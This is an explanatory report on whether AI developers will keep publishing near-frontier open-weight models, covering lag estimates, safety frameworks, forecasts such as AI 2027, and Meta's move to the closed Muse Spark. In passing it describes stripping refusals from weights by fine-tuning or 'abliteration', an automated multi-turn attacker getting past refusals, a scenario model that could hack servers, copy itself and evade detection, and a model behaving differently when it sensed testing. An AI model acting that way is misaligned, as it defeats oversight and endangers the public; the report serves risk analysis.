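# Will AI developers keep releasing near-frontier open weights as capabilities grow?

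## What open-weight release is, and what it would mean for it to stop

An open-weight model is an AI model whose developer has published its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so that anyone can download, run and modify it. A large language model has billions of weights, and the biggest models have more than a trillion. The weights and the model's code are enough to run it. Training can take months on thousands of specialised chips, but anyone with a fast connection and enough disk space can copy the published weights. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its developer's app or programming interface, or not at all. The leading models of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are closed.

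Since 2024 the strongest open-weight models have stayed within months of the strongest closed ones. Meta led open-weight developers in 2024 with Llama 3.1. The Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot (maker of the Kimi models) and Z.ai (maker of the GLM models) then took the lead. Amazon released Ergo, the best American open-weight model to date, on December 1, 2026. As models get better at tasks such as breaking into computer systems, some people expect developers or governments to stop open-weight releases.

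### Open weights and open source

Developers often call their releases "open source", which usually overstates how open they are. In software, the phrase means that anyone can read, change and redistribute the source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, has written a version for AI that also asks developers to explain what data they trained on. *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a report by Mozilla, which campaigns for open source, covers sixteen notable open releases and finds that none includes this explanation. People who download such a model can run it and train it further, but they cannot rebuild it from scratch.

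The missing data matters less for questions of risk than it might seem. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) point out in *Beyond the Binary* that the weights are what someone needs to repurpose a model. They also doubt that licences can do much to control how a model is used. Meta's licence prohibited military uses of its models, but people in China allegedly used them for military purposes.

### What a developer gives up by publishing

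Every request to a closed model passes through computers that the developer controls. The developer can log requests, screen them with a classifier (a separate program that looks for dangerous requests), ban users, fix safeguards that turn out to be weak, or withdraw the model. Publishing the weights permanently ends all of these options, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 analysis by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). People can copy the files, share them and run them on private machines that nobody monitors.

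Once a model's weights are released, others can run it without the developer's involvement. For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded the model from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, and ran it on its own cloud servers without sending any queries to Z.ai. A criminal group with enough computing power could do the same.

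Downloaded weights do keep one kind of safeguard, because developers train models to decline harmful requests. But users can undo this with fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or with "abliteration", which edits the weights to remove the refusals. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel report in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that Hugging Face already hosts thousands of such "uncensored" versions. Hundreds of them derive from gpt-oss, the model that OpenAI published in August 2025. Users can also weaken a model's safety training by accident when they fine-tune it for something harmless.

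This permanence is also a large part of why users like open weights. According to AISI, users (a hospital or a bank, for example) can run the model without sending data to anyone, adapt it to a narrow task, and rely on it without worrying that the provider will change or retire it.

### Why developers publish weights, and why they hold them back

Free weights attract users quickly, and some of those users later pay the developer for hosting or support. Publishing also helps with hiring, since many researchers want others to see and use their work. A company can use a free model to undercut a rival's paid one. On tasks that both models solved every time in AISI's tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task and GLM-5.2 cost $6.12. Governments believe their country gains influence when the world builds on its models. Some research, including some safety research, requires access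 to the weights.

The first reason to withhold weights is revenue, because once they are public any cloud company can sell access to the model without having paid to train it. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) put Anthropic's annualised revenue above $65 billion, attribute that revenue's rapid growth to coding and agentic work, and judge GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 capable of many of the same tasks. Rivals can also study published weights and build on them. Another reason is misuse. Anthropic at first gave its Claude Mythos Preview model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*). Finally, a developer may fear liability for harm done with copies it cannot recall.

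### Marginal risk and capability thresholds

Developers deciding whether a model is safe to publish can compare it with what is already available or hold it to a fixed standard. The two approaches can give opposite answers for the same model.

The comparison is a judgement of marginal risk, meaning the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and tools make possible. That risk depends on the release date as much as on the model. CAISI tests models on difficult "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the solver must break into a deliberately flawed program. DeepSeek V4 Pro, published in April 2026, solved about 32% of them, and GLM-5.2, published in June, solved 39%. If another developer had published a model that solved 40%, it would have given attackers a somewhat better tool than DeepSeek's in May, but almost nothing new by July. A model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which solved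 66%, would have added a great deal in either month.

OpenAI reasoned in this way about gpt-oss. Before the release, it fine-tuned the model to perform malicious tasks to see how dangerous others could make it, and concluded that the result was not substantially more dangerous than existing models, open or closed. Özcan and colleagues object that this baseline rises with every release. Several developers in turn could each conclude, correctly, that their own model adds little to the last one, and together they could reach a level of danger that none of them would have accepted in a single step. Including closed models in the baseline makes the problem worse. Developers of equally capable closed models still monitor their use, so attackers can't necessarily use those capabilities freely already.

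A capability threshold is a fixed standard, set at the level of dangerous ability where a developer's policy or a law requires new safeguards or forbids release. Developers set out their thresholds in safety frameworks, which are published policies on dangerous capabilities, how to test for them, and what the developer will do in response to the results. For example, a framework might require stronger protections for any model that can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon.

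When a closed model reaches a threshold, the developer can often go ahead after adding filters and closer monitoring. These protections run on the developer's servers, so they do not cover downloaded copies. The same threshold can therefore amount to a ban on publishing the weights, even where the framework does not mention open release. Testing open weights is also harder, because the tests need to measure how the model performs after someone has removed its refusals. CAISI notes that its safeguard tests, which relied on prompts alone, give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

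Thresholds bind only the developers that adopt them. In mid-2025, Özcan and colleagues found that developers' frameworks were very uneven. The French developer Mistral had published a policy on filtering inputs but nothing on testing for dangerous capabilities, and Meta had released new open-weight models without publicly assessing them against its own framework. One company could therefore release a model that another would have considered too dangerous.

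### How far behind open-weight models are

In this report, the frontier is the most capable models available to the public at a given time. The lag is the time between a closed model reaching a level of capability and an open-weight model matching it. A near-frontier model is one within about a year of the best public closed model on broad measures of capability.

The newest figures date from December 3, 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) used the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's common scale to find when a public closed model had first reached the score of each leading open-weight model. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo scored 323 and was 177 days behind. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

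In May 2026 Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the leading model by an average of four months since the start of the year. For each day, its researchers took the best open-weight model then available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. Epoch's earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months. The gap is longer for cyber skills alone. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026) put GLM-5.3 at least six months behind the closed frontier.

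CAISI borrows its method from the statistics of school exams. It treats models as students and benchmark tasks as questions, and assumes that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ−δ)). Fitting this formula to all the results gives each model a single ability score, which CAISI can compare with the scores of older models. In its May 2026 evaluation, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier.

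| Who measured | When (2026) | Open-weight model | What they compared | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka | December | Kimi K3.1 Pro | broad capability | 3 months |
| Raschka | December | Amazon Ergo | broad capability | 6 months |
| Barry | October | GLM-5.3 | cyber | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | broad capability | about 6 months |
| CAISI | July | GLM-5.2 | cyber | about 4 months |
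| AISI | July | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | cyber | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | May | best available each day | broad capability | 4 months |
| CAISI | May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | broad capability | 8 months |

Much of the spread comes from the choice of tests. On the benchmarks DeepSeek selected for its report, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance and included some that are not public. On a well-known public test of software engineering, V4 Pro scored 74% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 79%. On PortBench, a private CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, the scores were 44% and 60%. Epoch AI has seen the same pattern more widely, and thinks a plausible reason is that open-weight developers work harder at raising their scores on public tests.

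The measured lag also depends on what counts as catching up. Epoch AI treats an open-weight model as having caught up unless the older closed model is better by a statistically clear margin. If it instead required the open-weight model to have the higher score, its estimated lag would be six months instead of four. The date of measurement matters too, because the lag shrinks on the day of an open-weight release and then grows until the next one. Raschka had Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, and 93 days behind a month later.

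All these figures probably overstate somewhat how well open-weight models compare with closed ones, because they cover only public models and the leading companies do not always release their best. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), a newsletter essay, adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful in practice than open ones with similar scores. AISI does mention an error in the other direction, since it made no special effort to get the best performance out of the open-weight models it tested.

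Taken together, these estimates suggest that the best open-weight models are 3 to 8 months behind the frontier. The higher figures come mostly from private tests and tests of cyber skills. It is less clear whether the gap is growing or shrinking. Epoch's estimate of the general gap rose slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, while AISI found that the cyber gap had narrowed from the 6 to 10 months it measured through most of 2025. On any of these estimates, the best open-weight models are near-frontier today.

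### Three ways release could stop

Near-frontier open-weight releases could stop in three ways. Most obviously, developers could choose to stop, because publishing costs them revenue or because a model has reached a threshold in their safety framework. A government could also forbid release, either outright or by setting conditions that no open release can meet. Finally, developers might still want to publish, and be free to, but no longer have the money, chips or know-how to build near-frontier models.

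Interconnects expects this third kind of trouble to reach the Chinese open-weight companies first, with funding difficulties possible before the end of 2026 and weaker models three to nine months after that. Z.ai's recent history is evidence against this. The company earned only $105 million in 2025, but investors valued it at $7 billion when it listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 and at about $65 billion by mid-July, according to CAISI. At that valuation, the company can raise a lot of money by selling shares, at least while investors remain enthusiastic.

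Matching an existing model also takes fewer resources than being the first to reach its level. CAISI rated DeepSeek V4 Pro about equal to OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. Training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) used to train a model, serves as a proxy for capability in several laws. Epoch AI estimates that V4 Pro took about 10^25 FLOPs to train and, more speculatively, that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25. If those estimates are right, DeepSeek reached the same level with about a seventh of the computation. Later developers benefit from methods that have spread since the first model came out, and some also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. An open-weight developer that lost access to chips or to those outputs would find it harder to keep up.

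Whatever the cause, one developer stopping is very different from all of them stopping. If no Chinese company had published any weights in the second half of 2026, Amazon Ergo would still have been available on December 3. The lag on Raschka's measure would then have been at most 177 days instead of 93, so losing a whole country's developers would have added at most about three months. The effect might grow with time, since open-weight developers learn from one another's releases, but it would still be far from an end to open release.

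If every developer stopped releasing open weights at once, existing copies of Kimi K3.1 Pro would still count as near-frontier until about September 2027, because the model matches what the closed frontier could do at the start of September 2026. After that, the gap would widen for as long as closed models kept improving.

Developers could also take a middle course and keep releasing weights, but later. A developer might sell access to a model for some months before publishing its weights, or publish only its second-best model. AISI treats the lag as time to prepare, when defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have similar tools without the safeguards. An eleven-month lag would give defenders far more time than a three-month lag, even though both fall within the definition of near-frontier.

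The answer to the title question is yes if at least one developer anywhere keeps publishing weights that match closed models within about a year on broad measures, even as closed models improve past the levels defined as dangerous in safety frameworks. The answer is no if a full year passes in which nobody publishes such a model, whether by choice, because of law or for lack of means. Small or old models do not count towards a yes, and neither do weights that only approved users can download. If developers publish only up to a fixed capability level, the answer becomes no once the frontier has moved a year past that level. The hardest case to classify is a model that matches the frontier in general but from which the developer has removed dangerous knowledge, for example in biology. It counts as a yes under this definition, although removing that knowledge would remove part of the danger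 that makes people ask the question.

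## What forecasts of advanced AI assume about open weights

Several widely read forecasts describe how AI might overtake people at almost everything within a few years. They focus mainly on one or two companies that keep their best models closed, and contain little about open-weight models. The forecasters rarely predict outright that open release will end. Some expect open models to fall too far behind to matter, while others want governments to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals. Critics reply that open models will keep spreading, and that a forecast without them leaves out much of the danger.

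### How open models drop out of AI 2027

In *AI 2027* (2025), Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues imagine a fictional American company, OpenBrain, building superintelligence (AI far better than people at nearly every mental task) by the end of 2027. Its main rival is a fictional Chinese company, DeepCent. *AI 2027* mentions open models only twice. In early 2026, several public models, including an open-weight one, match Agent-0, OpenBrain's best public model of late 2025. OpenBrain responds by releasing a better model. Near the end of 2027, in one of the two endings, activists talk about open source while the public turns against AI.

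The story therefore puts the best open-weight model a few months behind in early 2026, close to the four months that Epoch AI measured. It then stops mentioning open models, though no developer in it announces an end to open release. Not long afterward, OpenBrain stops selling access to its best closed models.

In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain's safety team finds in January 2027 that its new model, Agent-2, might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. OpenBrain keeps the model in-house. Kokotajlo and colleagues put "responsibly" in ironic quotation marks when they describe this decision, because the company also wants Agent-2 for its own research. They add in a note that OpenBrain is still improving the model quickly and has no particular reason to sell it yet.

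The part of AI 2027 most relevant to open weights concerns a closed model, Agent-3-mini, a cheaper version of OpenBrain's best model. OpenBrain starts selling access to it in July 2027. A week earlier, outside testers had fine-tuned it on public data about biological weapons and found that it gave amateurs alarmingly good instructions. The government in the story thinks that terrorists who got hold of the weights would have a significant chance of destroying civilisation. The model is of little use to them only because it runs on OpenBrain's servers and resists attempts to trick it. OpenBrain had removed the weapons data from its training, but according to a note in the scenario, it would be fairly simple to collect such data online and train it back in, so the filtering would not have made the weights safe to publish.

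The reason Chinese developers would stop is clearer. In the scenario, the Chinese government merges the country's AI research into one project led by DeepCent from mid-2026. In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) argues that China has no incentive to give up open source until its methods match America's and publishing them might help the Americans. In this timeline, China stays about six months behind until it steals Agent-2 in early 2027, and it adopts strict secrecy by the middle of that year. China would therefore stop because it had caught up, whether or not its models were dangerous.

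This argument is mainly about research methods, and a company can publish weights while keeping its methods secret. But Dean also expects the merged Chinese project to start guarding its weights in 2026 for fear of American sabotage, and a government that guards a model's weights is unlikely to let anyone publish them.

### Secrecy and nonproliferation

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. Its security chapter, *Lock Down the Labs*, gives a reason open models might fall behind even without a ban. Until about 2022, AI companies published most of their methods, so anyone with enough money and chips could build a decent model. Then the leading companies stopped publishing them. Aschenbrenner expected the gap between closed and open models to widen a lot over the next couple of years, and thought the leaders' secret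 methods could help as much as having 10 or 100 times more computing power.

The gap between public open and closed models had not widened in this way by December 2026, when the best open-weight model was about three months behind on Raschka's measure. Aschenbrenner allowed for an exception if the leading companies leaked their secrets, and warned that the companies were guarding them badly. The gap may also be wider when unreleased models are counted.

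Aschenbrenner also expects the US government to impose strict secrecy as superintelligence approaches. The chapter is mainly about theft, but his point that a thief can use a model without any of the protections its developer put around it also applies to anyone who downloads a published model.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, worry that AI systems skilled at hacking and virology will spread widely and make it easier for small groups to carry out catastrophic attacks. In *AI Safety Newsletter #49*, the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks directs, divides their plan into deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Under deterrence, great powers would threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to dominate the world through AI. Nonproliferation means keeping the most capable models and large amounts of computing power away from weaker and more reckless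 actors. The plan relies on governments. Hendrycks (2025), in *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, writes that voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop states from racing for military advantage.

Publishing the weights of a model that could help build a bioweapon would defeat the nonproliferation part of the plan in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Limits on computing power would still constrain anyone who wanted to run thousands of copies, but someone who only wants instructions and some help with failed laboratory steps needs very little computing power. The paper explains why governments should keep such models from spreading, but it doesn't predict that they will.

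### Forecasts in which open models keep spreading

Dickson (2025), in *It Is Untenable That Near-Future AI Scenario Models Like “AI 2027”…*, objects that forecasters never explain why open models would go away, or how governments could agree on and enforce a worldwide ban within two or three years. *AI 2027* does mention open models, contrary to Dickson's claim, but it offers neither explanation. Dickson expects open models to stay about a year behind the frontier, but thinks they would still be more dangerous than closed models in some ways, because states such as North Korea could use them and some people would deliberately run them without safeguards.

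In a later post, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks of Open Models*, Dickson makes the same complaint about an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. The essay is nearly 20,000 words long and covers the AI risks of the next one to five years, but it doesn't discuss open models.

Kokotajlo's reply to Dickson in the comments shows that *AI 2027* does not depend on open releases ending. Kokotajlo thinks a minor lab might release an open-weight model in 2028 that is as good as OpenBrain's model from February 2027, although the obvious risks might deter it. By then superintelligent AIs would be working for the government, and they would probably find and stop any terrorists who used the model. Kokotajlo says twice that he is not confident in this view.

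This is the closest thing to a numerical forecast of the future lag by an author of the scenario. Measured from February 2027, the lag would be 11 to 22 months. But in the story, OpenBrain never releases its February model, and the public first gets a model about as good in July 2027. An open-weight equivalent in the first half of 2028 would be less than a year behind the public frontier, which is close enough to count as near-frontier.

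Other forecasters also describe futures in which open release continues. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a think tank in Brussels, sorts its scenarios by how fast AI improves and how few organisations control the best systems. In "The Plateau", a shortage of data limits progress, models still get basic reasoning wrong in 2026, and American investment stalls. Europe builds on open-source work, and by 2027 the frontier has shifted to smaller, cheaper models that people run locally. Open models spread in this scenario without becoming very dangerous, because AI progress in general has stalled. Progress had not stalled in this way by December 2026.

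State of AI, a yearly industry report, gives distribution and politics as reasons an American company might publish frontier weights. It suggests watching whether Reflection AI can show that a venture-funded company can survive by building open frontier models, and whether Chinese open-weight models keep narrowing the gap and win real business use.

The table sets out who would stop publishing in each forecast, and why.

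| Forecast | Who stops | At what capability | Route | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo and colleagues | in one ending, the five US companies behind OpenBrain lose their AI projects | AI that outperforms human AI researchers | government | November 2027 |
| Dean | China's merged national project | methods as good as America's | choice, under state direction | by mid-2027 |
| Situational Awareness | nobody has to, because open developers fall behind | on the way to human-level AI | lack of know-how | from about 2024 to 2026 |
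| Hendrycks and colleagues | any developer of models that rogue actors could misuse | serious help with bioweapons or hacking | government | before rogue actors get such models |
| Kokotajlo's reply to Dickson | perhaps nobody | – | – | open release may continue in 2028 |
| Dickson | nobody, without worldwide regulation | – | government, if at all | not within two or three years |
| CFG, "The Plateau" | nobody | AI stalls early | – | open models still spreading in 2027 |

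### The argument in four steps

People who expect open release to stop before models become dangerous are assuming that more capable models are more dangerous, that someone will recognise the danger before the weights are out, that the developer or its government will then act on it, and that no other developer able to build such a model will publish one.

The forecasters argue most strongly that capability and danger are linked. In *AI 2027*, the training that teaches a model to write code and browse the web also makes it a good hacker, so a developer cannot easily teach those skills without also teaching hacking. There is more disagreement about biological weapons. Kokotajlo told Dickson that few groups want to build a supervirus, and that the open models of 2025 to 2027 would not be good enough to build one on their own. Kokotajlo would be much more worried by evidence of ten groups that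 had the motive and lacked only the expertise.

The forecasters give less attention to whether anyone would recognise the danger in time. The testers of Agent-3-mini rightly fine-tune the model as an attacker would, but they get it only a week before launch. A company about to publish weights would need to run the same test and be willing to cancel the release over the result. Recognising the danger in time matters less to the forecasts of Aschenbrenner and Dean, since a developer can fall behind or turn secretive without noticing that its models are dangerous.

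Aschenbrenner cites a precedent from physics to support the claim that someone would act. In 1939 and 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard urged colleagues to stop publishing their work on nuclear fission, in case it helped Nazi Germany build a bomb. Most refused at first, because secrecy went against their habits, but they gave way in time. The precedent shows that a research community can quickly become secretive once it believes in a military threat. It gives less reason to expect the same of AI companies in rival countries, which would have to hold back at the same time while competing. In *AI 2027*, governments and companies act mostly for other reasons. OpenBrain withholds Agent-2 partly to use it, and the President closes down American rivals to protect OpenBrain's lead.

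The claim that nobody else would publish is the weakest. Suppose ten developers could each build a dangerous model, and each has an 80% chance of deciding not to publish it. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten hold back is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. With only two developers, it is 64%. Real developers influence one another, and one law can bind many of them at once, so these figures are only illustrative. But they show how much the claim depends on consolidation in *AI 2027*, where very few people could still publish a frontier model once China has combined its companies and Washington has shut down OpenBrain's American rivals.

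Aschenbrenner supports the same claim with a different argument, that outsiders who lack the leaders' methods cannot build an equal model at all. A commenter on Dickson's post gives a reason for doubt. In 2025 other developers copied "reasoning" (training models to work through a problem before answering) within months of its first appearance. One fine-tuning run that cost about $4,500 made a tiny open model competitive with frontier models at high-school mathematics, though at nothing else. Governments can find a company that needs a huge data centre, much as they can find a uranium enrichment plant, but if later advances are as cheap to copy, neither secrecy nor control of large data centres would hold open developers back for long.

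### What changes if someone keeps publishing

Both endings of *AI 2027* depend on only two AI projects mattering. The United States and China agree to replace their AI systems with a jointly designed one that runs on special chips. Kokotajlo and colleagues explain in one ending that the two countries do not have to track down every old chip, because once most of the chips on both sides run the new system, anyone who wanted to break the treaty would face overwhelming force. That threat might well deter a government, but it would do much less to stop a small group running downloaded weights on a few old machines.

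In the story, the theft of Agent-2 pulls China almost level with OpenBrain and pushes both governments into much tighter security. The theft would also matter less if some open-weight developer were six months behind, because China could then download a similar model by the end of the summer. Guarding weights protects a country's lead only until someone publishes an equally good model. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years would leave a reasonable margin for making superintelligence safe, but one or two months would leave none.

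Terrorists could get help with bioweapons earlier than the scenario's plot allows for. Agent-1, which OpenBrain releases in early 2026, could already give them substantial help. OpenBrain reassures the government that the model will refuse. But in the story, an open-weight model catches up with Agent-0 within months. At the same pace, an open equivalent of Agent-1 would appear before the end of 2026, and users can strip the refusals from downloaded weights. The main remaining reason to expect no attack is then Kokotajlo's point that few people want such weapons.

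Agent-3-mini makes the problem worse. If open models still trailed closed ones by three to eight months, as they do today, an open equivalent of Agent-3-mini would be available between October 2027 and March 2028. In the safer of the story's two endings, superintelligence does not arrive until April 2028, so for one to six months anyone could download a model that the government thinks could end civilisation, with no superintelligence to stop them. This estimate is generous to open-weight developers, since it assumes that they keep pace while AI speeds up OpenBrain's research many times over. Still, it shows that Kokotajlo's answer depends on superintelligence arriving before dangerous open models do.

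Dickson points out that a slowdown might make the leading AI safer but also lengthen the period in which people can misuse open models and no superintelligence exists to protect anyone. In the safer ending, OpenBrain stops using its most advanced model, spends months building one it can trust, and loses its lead over DeepCent. Open-weight developers would also gain ground in those months.

### How much a lag of a year matters

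Kokotajlo argues for ignoring open models because AI improves so quickly. He says a year is already a long time in AI, and a year-old model will be irrelevant once AI is improving itself. When Dickson asked for research that supports this, Kokotajlo pointed to the AI Futures Project's own forecasts of how fast AI will improve. He offered no survey of other researchers because, he said, hardly anyone has thought seriously about the question.

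Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, said in an interview with 80,000 Hours that a small lead in AI becomes a large one if AIs improve faster than exponentially, because the ratio between the leader and the others then grows. If every AI improves exponentially, that ratio stays the same. In his worst case, a single breakthrough lets whoever finds it pull away from everyone else.

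The effect of a fixed lag depends on how capability grows. Suppose an open-weight developer always reaches the leader's level τ years late. If capability grows as e^(gt), where g is the growth rate and t is time in years, the leader is always e^(gτ) times as capable as the open-weight developer. If the growth rate instead rises towards some date T, with capability equal to 1/(T − t), the ratio is 1 + τ/(T − t). With a lag of half a year, the leader is 1.25 times as capable two years before T, but 6 times as capable about five weeks before it. *AI 2027* describes a rising growth rate, with OpenBrain's AIs making a year's worth of progress in research methods every week by September 2027.

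If AI progress accelerates this sharply, Kokotajlo is probably right that open models could not compete with the leaders for power. Whether an old model can help someone make a pathogen depends instead on the model and on the defences against the pathogen. In a July 2025 essay that Kokotajlo reposted as *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Buterin argued that in the story, the leading AI gains vast new powers while everyone else's ability to defend themselves stays about the same. If defences improve along with AI, people could live with more capable open models than *AI 2027* suggests.

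The forecasters have changed their dates since publication, but the changes don't address open weights. In July 2025, the AI Futures Project added a note that pushed back its median date for an AI better than any human programmer by a year and a half. In November 2025, it added another note explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year for human-level AI and that the authors' median estimates were somewhat later. It keeps its latest dates on a separate page. A later date gives open-weight developers more time to publish increasingly capable models before AI starts to improve itself rapidly.

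The speed of the last step to superintelligence matters even more. In *AI 2027*, it takes about a year for AI to go from doing most of a research engineer's job to outperforming people at everything. The project thinks this could happen up to five times faster or slower. If it took ten weeks, open-weight developers would have almost no time to catch up, and it would be reasonable to leave them out of the scenario. If it took five years, then even if open-weight developers were two years behind, anyone could download a model that does most of a research engineer's job about three years before superintelligence arrived.

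## Meta's move from open Llama models to closed ones

Meta is the most prominent company to have published strong open weights and then held back its best model. It began releasing its Llama models as open weights in February 2023. In April 2026 it launched a stronger model, Muse Spark, which outsiders could use only through Meta. Meta moved only partly away from open weights, and in October 2026 it published the weights of a large model again.

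### The 2024 argument for open release

In a July 2024 letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, explained why the company published Llama. He argued that open models would give more people the benefits of AI, stop a few companies from holding all the power, and help the technology spread more evenly and safely.

Zuckerberg also had business reasons for releasing Llama openly. Meta had spent years building its services on Apple's closed platform, and *Mark Zuckerberg Says Apple's 'Constrained' Platform Is the 'Major Reason'* (Shibu, 2024) reports that he did not want to depend on a rival's closed AI in the same way. Giving models away cost Meta less than it would have cost OpenAI, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising. Zuckerberg said in 2024 that releasing Llama did not undercut Meta's revenue, according to a later news report,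 *Zuckerberg signals Meta won't open source all of its 'superintelligence' AI models*.

The commitment had limits from the start. In an April 2024 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, Zuckerberg said that Meta had not promised to release everything it built, and that it would keep a model closed if the model's abilities changed qualitatively and releasing it seemed irresponsible. The Decoder reported that he was willing to release even a model that cost $10 billion, if it passed safety tests and the release benefited everyone involved. Meta might benefit, for example, if outside developers found cheaper ways to run the model. These conditions let Meta withhold a later model for safety or business reasons without breaking its word.

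### What Meta's framework forbids

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, Meta agreed to define the level of risk it would find intolerable. It did so in its *Frontier AI Framework*, published in February 2025, which covers cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Meta may release a moderate-risk model with suitable safeguards. If a model is high-risk, Meta limits access to it inside the company and does not release it until safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. If the risk is critical and no safeguard is enough, Meta stops development. According to Tom's Guide's *Meta acknowledges 'critical risk' AI systems that are too dangerous to develop*, only a small number of experts may then use the model, and Meta must protect it against theft.

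None of these levels applies specifically to open weights, but a model that passes as a closed release could fail as an open one, because filters and bans do not work on downloaded copies.

The 2025 framework set its thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic attack. This is close to a test of marginal risk, since a model that only matches what attackers can already download does not uniquely enable an attack. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, welcomed Meta's admission that some models might be too dangerous to release, but criticised the framework for covering only deliberate misuse. Meta's 2026 replacement, the *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, also covers loss of control over AI systems, and its test for attacks is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to one. The new wording is stricter, because a model can contribute substantially even when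 others like it exist.

### Llama 4 and the new laboratory

In January 2025 Zuckerberg told investors that Llama 3 was meant to make open models competitive with closed ones, and that the goal for Llama 4 was to lead. That spring, after Llama 4 came out, he warned that some benchmarks could mislead and said Meta would judge its models mainly by how they worked in its products. The programmer Simon Willison recorded both remarks on his weblog.

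Llama 4 disappointed many developers. Meta had announced a much larger version, Behemoth, but never released it. ThreatCluster's *Meta's Muse Spark Model*, a digest of press reports, describes the project as abandoned. Meta released the Llama 4 models without a public assessment against its framework, which was then two months old.

In June 2025 Meta invested $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang. It reorganized its AI work as Meta Superintelligence Labs. At the end of July, Zuckerberg published a letter on "personal superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that works for each individual. He still wanted to share the benefits widely, but wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns, so Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" (Fortune, 2025).

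The new laboratory spent nine months rebuilding Meta's training methods. Meta said it could now match Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the computation (Fortune, 2026). It launched the resulting model, Muse Spark, on April 8, 2026 without publishing its weights.

### What Meta found when it tested Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated April 28, 2026, describes the tests behind the launch decision. Before adding safeguards, Meta rated the model "high risk" for chemical and biological weapons. Meta could not rule out that a public release would materially help someone carry out one of the attacks described in its framework.

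Some of the tests measured skills useful in both medicine and weapons work. On the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks about practical problems in virology lab work, Muse Spark scored 49.7, about the same as OpenAI's GPT-5.4 (49.5) and slightly above Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.9). On ProtocolQA, a test of finding faults in laboratory procedures, it scored 87.3, between GPT-5.4 (77.5) and Gemini (89.9). It was weaker at using biological design software, scoring 46.2 compared with 58.5 and 59.5 for the other two.

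Meta also tested Muse Spark on what it calls bottlenecks, the difficult steps that might hold back someone trying to make and use a weapon. It compared the model with three unnamed open models.

| Bottleneck test | Muse Spark | Open model A | Open model B | Open model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 | 25.0 | 29.0 |
| Carrying out an operation | 92.0 | 92.0 | 62.0 | 33.0 |

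In the other two areas, Meta rated the risk moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65.4% of the hacking puzzles in a test called Cybench, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93%. Meta also judged the model too limited to escape human control in the ways its framework describes. Apollo Research, an outside testing group, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined. In a follow-up, Meta found that this awareness changed the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested dangerous capabilities.

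To reduce the chemical and biological risk, Meta trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept making them, and monitored users' behaviour over longer periods. The deployed system then refused 98% of requests on one test of biological misuse and 99.4% on a test about chemical agents. Meta concluded that the remaining risk was moderate or lower and approved the model for use in its assistant, Meta AI.

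This approval covered only Meta's own service. The report's abstract and risk summary reach no conclusion about open weights, so the high-risk rating is not a finding that Muse Spark was unsuitable for open release. The safeguards do give a reason to think it was unsuitable. Detection and monitoring would not have covered downloaded copies, leaving only the model's refusals, which were not especially strong. On a general test of harmful requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several messages got past them 44.6% of the time, compared with 37.6% for GPT-5.4 and 31.7% for Claude Opus 4.6.

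On the bottleneck tests, however, open model A did as well as Muse Spark on one and slightly better on another, and anyone could already download it. Compared with the models already available, publishing Muse Spark would have added little to the biological danger and somewhat more to the chemical danger. Meta judged the model on its own, which may be why its "high risk" rating was stricter than one based on added risk would have been.

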